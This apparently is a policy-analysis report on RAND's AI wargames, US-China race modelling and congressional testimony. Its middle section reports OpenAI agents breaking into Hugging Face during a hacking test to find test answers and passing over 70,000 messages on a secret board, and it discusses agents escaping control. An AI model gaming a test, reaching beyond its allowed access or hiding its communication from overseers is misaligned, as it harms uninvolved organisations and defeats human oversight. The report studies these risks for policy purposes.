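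RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from these games, and its researchers then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. This is a practical way to handle notes from 26 discussions, but it may favour common points over a well-argued objection that only one person raised.

In the Societal Warfare scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about AI, starting with an information campaign about lost jobs and unsafe technology and escalating to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran this two-hour game seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played members of the Principals Committee.

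RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes players who struggled to tell genuine protest from foreign influence quickly enough to act. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. State and local officials might face the foreign campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems involved.

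The players also concluded that hostile stories about AI succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the stories are convincing. They may be right, but the game can't confirm it, because nobody played the public and the scenario already assumed the campaign would cause unrest. RAND's advice to treat public trust as a national security priority would need support from research on how people respond to propaganda.

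### What came up again and again

RAND has published reports on at least two other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six games in which China begins a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games with 119 participants, in which a virus made with AI accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic while states and other groups try to acquire similar weapons.

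| Scenario | Games | What players found hard to judge | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Whether claims about AGI were true, and whether being first gives a lasting advantage | Independent technical assessment and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Who was responsible, and whether more attacks would follow | Rapid analysis of AI models and targeted shutdowns |
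| Viral Uplift | 10 | Whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular attackers | Earlier warning of outbreaks |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | How to compete with China without causing unrest at home | Faster support for workers and independent evaluation of AI models |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | Whether foreign powers were behind the unrest | Faster attribution and better coordination with states and allies |

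The most consistent finding is that the government can't see for itself what advanced AI systems are doing or can do. Players needed this information to check a company's claim, trace an attack or plan for job losses, and in each case the companies knew more than the government did. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from RAND's European exercises, where governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. International negotiations were also too slow to help during the crisis.

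China is a suspect or a rival in most of these scenarios, but players also wanted its help against a rogue AI. In Two Moonshots, the players most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China, while those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's.

The games in the five reports used the same basic format, the analysts looked for the same things in the notes, and Gregory Smith was an author of every report, so the reports should not be counted as five independent confirmations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* offers some outside support. It describes exercises that the institute ran in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The exercises suggested that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current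 and near-future models could do.

Players tended to assume that the government would have to fill the gaps. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five exercises, interviews and published research to consider what others could do. For instance, insurers and large customers could require better safety practices from AI developers, and companies that use AI in important decisions could make sure a person can override it. Such measures could begin under existing law, but they would work best against ordinary carelessness. Raising a company's insurance premiums, for example, would do little about agents that have already escaped.

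### What a game can show

Girven describes the aim of the games as "not prediction but preparedness". In one game, robots kill 26 people. RAND wrote that crisis and asked everyone to accept it, so neither the game nor the number of players who took it seriously is evidence of how likely such an attack is.

RAND also chose the players. For Robot Insurgency, it looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then added people who had shown an interest in AI or whom its own experts recommended. They were well placed to imagine a response, but probably took the danger more seriously than a typical cabinet would. They also faced none of the pressures of a real crisis, such as frightened voters or a president who disagrees.

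The games don't test whether a response would work. RAND wrote the second turn of Robot Insurgency in advance, so the agents spread around the world no matter what the players had recommended a week earlier. A group that shut down half the country's data centers would have received essentially the same bad news as one that did nothing.

The players also didn't have to choose within a budget. People who face an imaginary disaster will ask for almost anything that might help, so a long list of missing capabilities doesn't show which to buy. Smith and colleagues planned to address this by running the scenario again with some of the capabilities already in place, such as rapid analysis of an attack. Comparing the two versions could show whether those capabilities change players' decisions, but not whether the decisions would succeed.

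The games are better at finding gaps in a plan. If several experienced officials want to switch off dangerous machines but none of them knows who has the authority or the means, it is useful to find that out before a crisis. One good question is enough to reveal such a gap, so a small group is less of a weakness here than in a survey. RAND says it has run hundreds of games, but the five reports cover 53, so its staff may know of other gaps.

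### The game and the Hugging Face attack

Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 or early 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely by themselves. RAND was therefore right to treat an attack by uncontrolled agents as a near-term problem, although the real attack was far less serious than the simulated one.

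The agents reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but nobody died, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described the impact as limited. The agents kept running on OpenAI's computers and, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), did not copy their weights elsewhere, so OpenAI could still switch them off. In the game, the agents have spread around the world and no single company can stop them.

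Their motive was also easier to understand. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). The game's agents have no known motive, so their next actions are harder to predict.

The question of who was responsible arose, as it had in the game. The attack happened on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent was behind it. OpenAI did not announce that the agents were its own until 21 July. In the game, the government identifies the attacker after about a week, but in the real case the public learned who was responsible from the developer. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* notes that the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York would not have required anyone to report the incident. This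 supports the finding in RAND's European exercises that governments depend on what developers choose to tell them.

The incident also exposed a problem missing from Smith and colleagues' list of needs. Players had wanted AI tools to defend against attacks by AI. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the request, so it turned to a Chinese model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that the model was open-source. Hugging Face used a model that was already available, whereas the players had imagined that diplomats would have to arrange Chinese help through a back channel.

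After the attack, members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require AI companies to be able to shut down their systems from a single point. Such a switch could have helped at OpenAI if someone had noticed the break-in early enough, but it would do little in RAND's scenario, where the agents are already running on other people's machines. Noticing a break-in may be harder than shutting the systems down. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board.

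RAND had already published separate work on emergency responses to a rogue AI, including *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). That paper also recommends better protection for model weights and a stronger safety culture at AI companies.

RAND's most direct comment on the July attack came in an interview on 23 July, when Sella Nevo said that a frontier model had just hacked an outside company "to achieve its goals". He used the incident mainly to warn that cybercriminals everywhere might eventually have the same abilities or better ones. That fear is reasonable, but no criminal was directing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and Nevo did not discuss how a developer or a government should stop such agents next time.

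## How does RAND weigh catastrophic risk against competition with China?

To prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a government could make AI companies test their models for longer before using them, but American companies might lose part of their lead if China did not do the same. Moving faster might preserve that lead, but it would leave less time to find faults and to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists. It might also frighten China into attacking before it fell too far behind.

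RAND has published several answers to this question. Its own researchers mostly advise the United States to keep developing AI, prepare for things to go wrong, and cooperate with China on a few shared dangers. One outside scholar whose paper RAND helped commission thinks a faster race could be safer, while another thinks the speed itself is the danger. The answer depends in large part on how much the winner would gain.

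### What would winning be worth?

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scenarios, all of which assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. The team drafted the scenarios from published research, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. The scenarios differ in who benefits and in whether one actor or many develop AGI.

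| Outcome | Many actors develop AGI | One actor dominates development |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Strengthens China or other US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Weakens both the United States and its adversaries | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

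Pavel and colleagues think the outcome will depend heavily on how centralised AGI development is. Concentrated development could give either the United States or an adversary a large advantage. Development by many actors might lead to shared governance, or to instability if non-state groups become much more powerful.

A centralised American project therefore looks like a gamble, because the same concentration of power leads to both The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage. The scenarios aren't very encouraging for supporters of a halt either, since in The Corked Bottle, according to a summary on geopolitic.ro (2025), the world stops development only after a large-scale AI malfunction.

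The table does not show how likely each outcome is. Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for the size of their effects, including some they thought unlikely, and the even spread of outcomes comes from how they built the grid. They also acknowledged that they had interviewed mainly AI experts, who may have paid more attention to the technology than to other influences on world politics.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks people overstate what a country would gain by winning the race to AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania center, he argues that AGI would not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country can protect its weapons with decoys, unpredictable movements, computers disconnected from outside networks, and several ways of delivering a warhead, and an attacker could never test its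 plan under real conditions. Even a state with a huge economic and military lead from AGI therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, or using AI to turn a society against itself.

Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, told RAND in August 2026 that the United States and China would find it harder than they hoped to turn advantages in AI into political dominance, because both would still depend on other countries for resources, components and markets. He based this on work with his colleague Salman Ahmed mapping what states need to gain power from AI. They expect emerging powers to fall further behind, since none has the necessary combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy.

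If Fearon and Chorev are right, coming second would be bad for the United States but not fatal, and accepting a large risk of catastrophe to avoid it would make little sense. Chorev's argument is stronger for the next few years than for a world with very capable AGI, which might find substitutes for some of what a country now has to import. Fearon's argument depends less on how advanced AI is, because a nuclear power needs only a few surviving warheads to make an invasion disastrous.

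However, leaders may not believe either argument. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection, much as Mitre does, that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, whether or not they are right.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know little about what their rivals can do or intend to do. Because a longer wait gives them more chances to miscalculate, she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable than a slow one. She also expects AGI to improve prediction, which could help governments avoid misunderstandings.

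Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the speed of the race is the problem. He says rivalry encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security, as is already happening in the commercial sector, and that the consequences get worse as models improve. He forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people do on computers, and that it would make cyber warfare and biological weapons much easier.

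Kreps's argument holds only if the race is transparent as well as fast, and a country racing for a decisive advantage has good reason to hide its progress. Jim Mitre, Joel Predd and the collection's other editors also ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely. The arrival of AGI might not end the uncertainty. Mitre and Predd have written that the threshold for AGI may be unknowable, and players in RAND's Two Moonshots game struggled to judge whether a company's claim to have built it was true.

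Brundage's argument has fewer gaps, although slowing down unilaterally could let a less careful rival take the lead, as Mitre said of an American moratorium. The pace of development matters less than whether developers use the time gained for testing.

### Where both countries have reasons to cooperate

In RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), Chase and Marcellino consider what incentives each of Mitre and Predd's five problems would give the two governments. They list only cooperation for two of the problems: non-experts who could make weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that act independently of people. Neither government could manage these dangers alone. They expect both competition and cooperation over shifts in power and over instability. Sudden decisive weapons are the only problem for which they also list conflict.

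Chase and Marcellino see some room for restraint even there. In November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The agreement was modest, but the researchers suggest building on it to reduce the chance that AI-enabled systems accidentally escalate a conflict. They expect cooperation to require careful diplomacy because each government thinks so badly of the other. Xi Jinping has publicly accused the United States and its allies of trying to contain and encircle China.

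The two problems marked only for cooperation probably involve some competition too. Neither government wants terrorists to have a model that could design a pathogen, but testing for that ability together would show each country how capable the other's models are. Restricting models whose weights anyone can download might also hurt China more than the United States, since Chinese experts reportedly see such models as a way to gain influence abroad.

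Formal arms control would be harder still. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, point out that nuclear programmes need facilities that inspectors can observe and that have few other uses. Military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so verifying compliance with a treaty would require deep access to a country's military and economic secrets.

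They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example with special hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. The cartel could reassure a government that a rival's new data center was not part of a weapons program. It would offer less protection against a civilian model that escapes its developer's control, because that model would be dangerous even if it were correctly labeled as civilian.

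### The race as a game

Researchers at RAND developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s (RAND, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). In this thought experiment, two people each do best by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) applies it to the United States and China. In the paper's first game, which the two countries play only once, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

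The scores in this table are simple illustrative values, not estimates of what AGI is worth. Higher is better.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| United States sabotages | US 4, China 0 | 1 each |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

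Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each intensifies the competition. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate. With the scores in the table, a country that sabotages gains one point now (4 instead of 3) but loses two points in every later round (1 instead of 3) if its rival never cooperates again. Cooperation can therefore last if each country values the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

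A wonder weapon could undo this. If betraying a cooperative rival were worth 20 points instead of 4, each country would have to value the next round about 89 per cent as much as the present one to keep cooperating. If the weapon also left the victim unable to retaliate, the attacker would not have to fear later punishment. This may be why repetition does not sustain cooperation in Root's model, though other payoffs could produce the same result.

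He ends with risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which he finds could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, suppose a contest costs each country two points, whoever starts it, because it makes a catastrophe more likely. Mutual cooperation still gives 3, but sabotaging a cooperative rival now gives only 2. A country should therefore cooperate if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it should still sabotage if it expects sabotage, since that gives −1 instead of −2.

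Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* says that the stag hunt, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, has a cooperative equilibrium, but that the players have to coordinate to reach it. In the example, each country should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the other will. The possibility of a first strike makes trust much harder. If a country lost ten more points by cooperating with a hostile rival, each would need to be about 92 per cent confident that the other would cooperate.

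*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also from RAND, gets a similar result from a model with different choices. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk of acceleration, both are likely to accelerate. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement not to becomes more stable.

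*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper from outside RAND, is more pessimistic about shared danger. It argues that a country that waits does not make a global catastrophe any less likely, because its rival carries on. The harm from the catastrophe is then the same whether the country races or waits, so even enormous harm gives it no reason to hold back. The two points in the stag hunt example cancel out in the same way when the rival is certain to sabotage.

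The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which waiting can help a country survive. Leaving aside the resources needed for the attack, a country with a one in ten chance of disarming its enemy should strike first only if success is worth more than nine times the harm of retaliation. The reason to wait grows stronger as the expected retaliation gets worse. The paper's model of a race to AGI includes no such retaliation.

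Several of these conclusions depend on the chosen payoffs. In the example, sabotage is the best choice in every case unless the shared risk subtracts more than one point, the amount a country gains by betraying a cooperative rival. Whether repetition helps depends on how large and how permanent that gain is. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the country that comes second still benefits from using AGI. A leader who expected the loser to face conquest would give second place a very low score and have more reason to race. Fearon's and Chorev's arguments would support a higher score.

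*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma fit a nuclear arms race but not AI. None of these models can show which payoffs are correct, and they leave out some factors that affect countries' choices. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, that both countries see the risks in the same way, and that governments, not companies, decide the pace.

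In the models, fear of catastrophe is not enough to make either government hold back. Each must also believe that its own restraint will affect what the other does, so inspections and reliable communication are useful in a way that unilateral promises are not.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project by secretly interfering with its training or physically attacking its data centers. Knowing this, no country would try. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

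Three RAND researchers criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Michael Mazarr restated their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. He warns that each side would grow more paranoid about the other, and that a mistake could lead to war.

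Mazarr also thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

His point about hundreds of targets is a stronger argument against bombing than against covert sabotage, which might need to damage only one important training run. But covert sabotage is a poor threat, since the victim may not know who did it or what it has to stop doing. Mueller's work on protecting AI projects suggests that sabotage is also hard to deter, because a country cannot easily threaten revenge against a saboteur it cannot identify. Both governments might then conclude that they could sabotage each other without facing retaliation, which is closer to Root's equilibrium than to the calm that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

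In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, supporters of MAIM answer the charge that it is "unilateral and coercive" by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it can be proportionate self-defence. That may be a good moral defence in a clear case, but it doesn't help a government decide whether a rival's large new model is a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial product.

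### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy relies on resilience and deterrence, and aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as adversaries acquire them. China would then have less to gain from an attack, and the United States would have less reason to panic over a Chinese breakthrough.

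The name comes from nuclear planning. A country whose missiles could survive an attack did not have to fire them at the first warning. In a September 2026 podcast from RAND (2026), Mueller compares the goal to the shift from the 1950s, when the superpowers feared surprise attack, to the late 1960s, when both had arsenals likely to survive one. Crises became less intense because leaders could wait. Frelinger says the aim is to gain time and make errors less dangerous.

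Mueller also compares AGI development to a boat in rapids, where a government can see only a little way ahead and has limited influence over the current. Governments may have more influence than this comparison suggests, since the United States already uses export controls and investment restrictions to affect who can build advanced AI. But resilience doesn't depend on accurate forecasts, and many resilience measures would also be useful in a war or a natural disaster.

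Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related harm. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no country would suddenly gain an overwhelming advantage. If progress is sudden instead, there may be no time to build the resilience his plan depends on.

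*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national strategy, because a country that falls behind at first could pull ahead later if it manages the risks better. This weakens the case that countries must choose between safety and success, at least if the early winner does not gain a permanent lead.

Frelinger and Mueller focus on avoiding conflict between countries. They acknowledge that people have other concerns about AI, but say little about what to do if an AI escapes human control. Their advice to spread data centers out and add backups would help American AI survive Chinese sabotage, but it could also make a runaway system harder to shut down. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game wanted to isolate infected data centers quickly.

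An hour's delay in a nuclear crisis gives leaders a chance to discover that a warning was false, but it would give AI agents that are copying themselves across the internet time to spread. A Rideout strategy would therefore need fast ways to detect and stop such agents, as well as testing that catches dangerous behaviour before release. Mazarr covers some of this by calling for better monitoring for loss of control and more work on keeping AI aligned with what people want.

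### The US-China talks

The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, according to CNAS (2026). When they met again in the United States that September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

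US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that by 11 November the talks had begun and the two governments were setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

These topics are similar to the ones where Chase and Marcellino thought the two governments' interests overlapped. The agreement shows that rivals can discuss AI accidents without first settling who should lead. It doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, so it fits Frelinger and Mueller's approach better than it fits a pause.

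In terms of Root's model, the talks do little to reduce the reward for winning, but they could make misplaced fear less likely. If American agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, for instance, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was not the start of a war. But China might not believe the warning, since a government planning a deliberate attack could send the same message. Sharing some technical evidence would make a warning more convincing, but it might reveal secrets about the AI model.

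Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the summit's limited results may be about as much as the U.S.-China relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and Trump does not want to share the American lead. McGuire still thinks talks could build confidence and help each government understand the risks.

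The channel also depends on what each government knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. The Hugging Face attack was such an incident, but existing state laws on frontier AI would not have required a report. Without a reliable way to learn about these incidents, the US government may be unable to warn the Chinese government in time.

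## What has RAND told Congress?

In 2023, RAND's witnesses urged Congress to consider requiring AI companies to report their largest computing clusters to the government, protect their models from theft, and submit the most powerful ones to independent assessment. In 2025, RAND's witness asked the government to prepare for AGI, and he requested no new rules in his prepared statement for the companies trying to build it.

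The proposals come from five hearings. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, testified at three in 2023, Jeff Alstott at one that September, and Jim Mitre at one in March 2025. Their written statements include a footnote stating that the opinions are the witness's own and that testimony "is not a research publication". RAND's reports go through a formal quality review. Witnesses often draw on those reports, but a claim in testimony, even from RAND's president, may have much less support.

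### Matheny's three hearings

In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) warned the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 8 March about new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons. He said security agencies would find AI difficult because companies develop it, mostly outside the government's security arrangements, and move faster than agencies can reorganise. Most of the people able to assess AI also work in the private sector. He added that AI leaves few of the clues that intelligence analysts use to tell harmful work from harmless work, or a deliberate act from an accident.

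The statement offers little evidence for these dangers. Its few citations are about competition with China and Russia, and include a Stanford ranking of countries and RAND's 2020 study of military AI. It cites no evidence that AI could help design a biological weapon, and RAND had not yet run its red-team study.

Matheny made eight requests, in cautious terms. He asked the government to "consider" a regulatory framework that weighed AI's risks and benefits for security, civil liberties and competitiveness. He also asked it to treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure, and to consider tracking where that hardware goes and what people use it for. He wanted private-sector experts to advise agencies through short or part-time appointments, and he wanted federal contracts to require safeguards against AI that misbehaves. His other requests covered cyber defence, international standards, intelligence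 on foreign developers, and biodefence.

No Republican senator questioned him. According to the official transcript, Senator Ron Johnson announced that his party would not attend because the committee had refused to let the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video. The other two witnesses talked mainly about harm AI was already doing. Alexandra Reeve Givens, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, described a Michigan system that had wrongly labelled up to 40,000 unemployment claims as fraudulent.

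The witnesses disagreed most clearly when the chairman, Gary Peters, asked about AGI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said it did not keep him up at night. He expected more powerful systems to cause the same harms as existing ones, such as sending someone to jail by mistake, and thought rules written for today's systems would adapt. Matheny began his answer with "I do not know". He said independent testing, control over where large amounts of computing power go, and more expertise among policymakers would be worthwhile whether AGI was near or far.

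Venkatasubramanian's argument applies to future harms that develop from present ones. A rule that makes hiring software fairer would not reduce the risk of a model helping someone make a pathogen, though a general requirement to test models before release might help with both.

Matheny also urged special caution about "open sourcing large language models that could be misused". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that open-sourcing was one way to make AI more transparent. Both points are sound, since outsiders can examine a published model more thoroughly but can also remove its safeguards. The participants moved on without weighing the benefit against the risk.

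On China, Matheny feared that AI could help a state design pathogens that target particular ethnic groups. He also said that the United States had an advantage because scientists from other countries want to move there and because its allies are technologically strong. He said that the United States and China each accounted for about 25 per cent of the world's research spending, but that including each country's allies raised the American share to about 65 per cent and left China's unchanged.

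On 19 April he testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, concentrating on theft. In RAND's video overview of that testimony, he says that if an adversary used AI to develop weapons, the model would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He therefore asked for cybersecurity requirements for the leading laboratories and export controls on chips and the equipment that makes them. He also wanted the United States to attract more foreign talent, because China had four and a half times its population and was producing more PhDs.

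An open letter published a few weeks earlier had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Matheny thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to "get their cybersecurity together". That argument would justify a pause only until the laboratories were secure, no matter how dangerous the models might be.

Matheny also suggested federal research on "how we break other countries' models", for instance by corrupting their training data, to slow progress elsewhere. This is in tension with a 2025 argument by three RAND researchers that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects could make war more likely. Matheny was proposing research, not a public threat, but a government that discovered the research might still feel threatened.

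Another witness, Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, warned against giving up the American lead. According to Defense Daily, he argued that China would require its models to have "socialist characteristics", and that this would be a serious problem if those models became the world's standard.

Matheny testified for the third time that year on 22 June, when he presented *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* to the House Science Committee. *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Advancing AI*, a summary by the social scientists' association COSSA, says that one of the main recommendations was for independent experts to red-team companies' systems. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said in her opening statement that she expected significant cybersecurity risks in the near term, and mentioned that some people feared existential risks.

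### Alstott's plan for powerful models

RAND's most detailed proposals came in September. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that oversight should cover the hardware, training and release of an advanced model. He said his testimony built on Matheny's. He also wrote that nobody can stop a model from spreading once a company publishes all of it online.

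His six requests were:

- **Large clusters:** owners of computing clusters big enough to train powerful AI, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, would report them to the government, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation on them.
- **Theft:** developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to protect them during and after training, as would the companies running the hardware.
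- **Independent assessment:** these models would undergo a risk assessment before training, tests at intervals during it and a safety review before release. The government could hold back a model that failed.
- **Sharing problems:** companies and agencies would have legal protection when they told one another about safety and security faults.
- **DNA customers:** companies that sell synthetic DNA, the machines that make it or remote laboratory services would check who their customers are.
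- **DNA orders:** providers would screen genetic material above a certain length, for example 50 base pairs (the units of DNA), for signs that it could form part of a pathogen.

Checking the customers of remote laboratories looks more important now than it did in 2023. If models can direct these laboratories by themselves, as Sella Nevo says, the laboratory's own checks might be the last chance to stop an attack.

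Alstott compared the independent assessment with the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. An inspector can work out where a rocket will fall and refuse a launch that would endanger houses, but nobody could predict a model's behaviour in the same way. Alstott said in his statement that the science of testing powerful AI for dangerous abilities was "still in [its] infancy". Under his plan, officials would have had to approve or reject models using tests that were not yet reliable. Testing at several stages would give them more chances to notice a problem but would not make the tests more reliable.

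He also wrote that oversight would not harm American innovation. He argued that faults are cheaper to fix when a company finds them early, and that customers would value safer products. Early fixes may be cheaper for some faults, but a company that has to hold back a finished model loses time and money, and Alstott did not estimate either loss.

### How a compute threshold would work

A compute threshold uses the amount of computing power needed to train a model as a rough guide to how capable it will be. Officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but its developer knows in advance roughly how much computing power training will take, so the rules can apply from the start.

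The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each chip can do per second, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 of them would do 4 × 10^18 operations per second and take about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take about a month.

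A cluster just large enough to fall under Alstott's reporting rule could train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, but only slowly, so the government would know about nearly every site where training such a model was practical. According to Alstott, that threshold was several times more than anyone had used to train a model by then, so the rule would have applied to the next generation of models, not existing ones.

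A developer could connect five clusters of 9,000 chips each and report none of them, unless the rules counted linked sites together. The threshold would also become less accurate with time. Alstott noted that algorithms were rapidly becoming more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained with an eighth of the threshold would be as capable as one trained at the threshold three years earlier, but the rules wouldn't apply to it. Chips also get faster and cheaper, so more companies would reach the threshold, some with models that no longer caused concern. An agency would have to revise the number regularly.

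Specialised biological models are harder to cover because many need much less computing power than a large language model. RAND's later index of biological tools judged them by what they could do, which takes longer than measuring computing power but is more relevant to the danger.

### How senators and other witnesses responded

Alstott spoke more confidently than RAND's evidence allowed when he stated that existing AI could already help non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. His written testimony cites no evidence for this. When the chair, Maggie Hassan, asked about the risk, he said RAND was still working out how large it was. RAND's red-team study was "not done", according to the transcript (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). The results, published four months later, showed no measurable benefit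 from using AI.

He argued that information was the last barrier to a biological attack. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear weapon still has to obtain the material for it, but human cells will reproduce a virus without the attacker's help. He also referred to "fairly recent close-ish calls" in classified records, which the public can't check.

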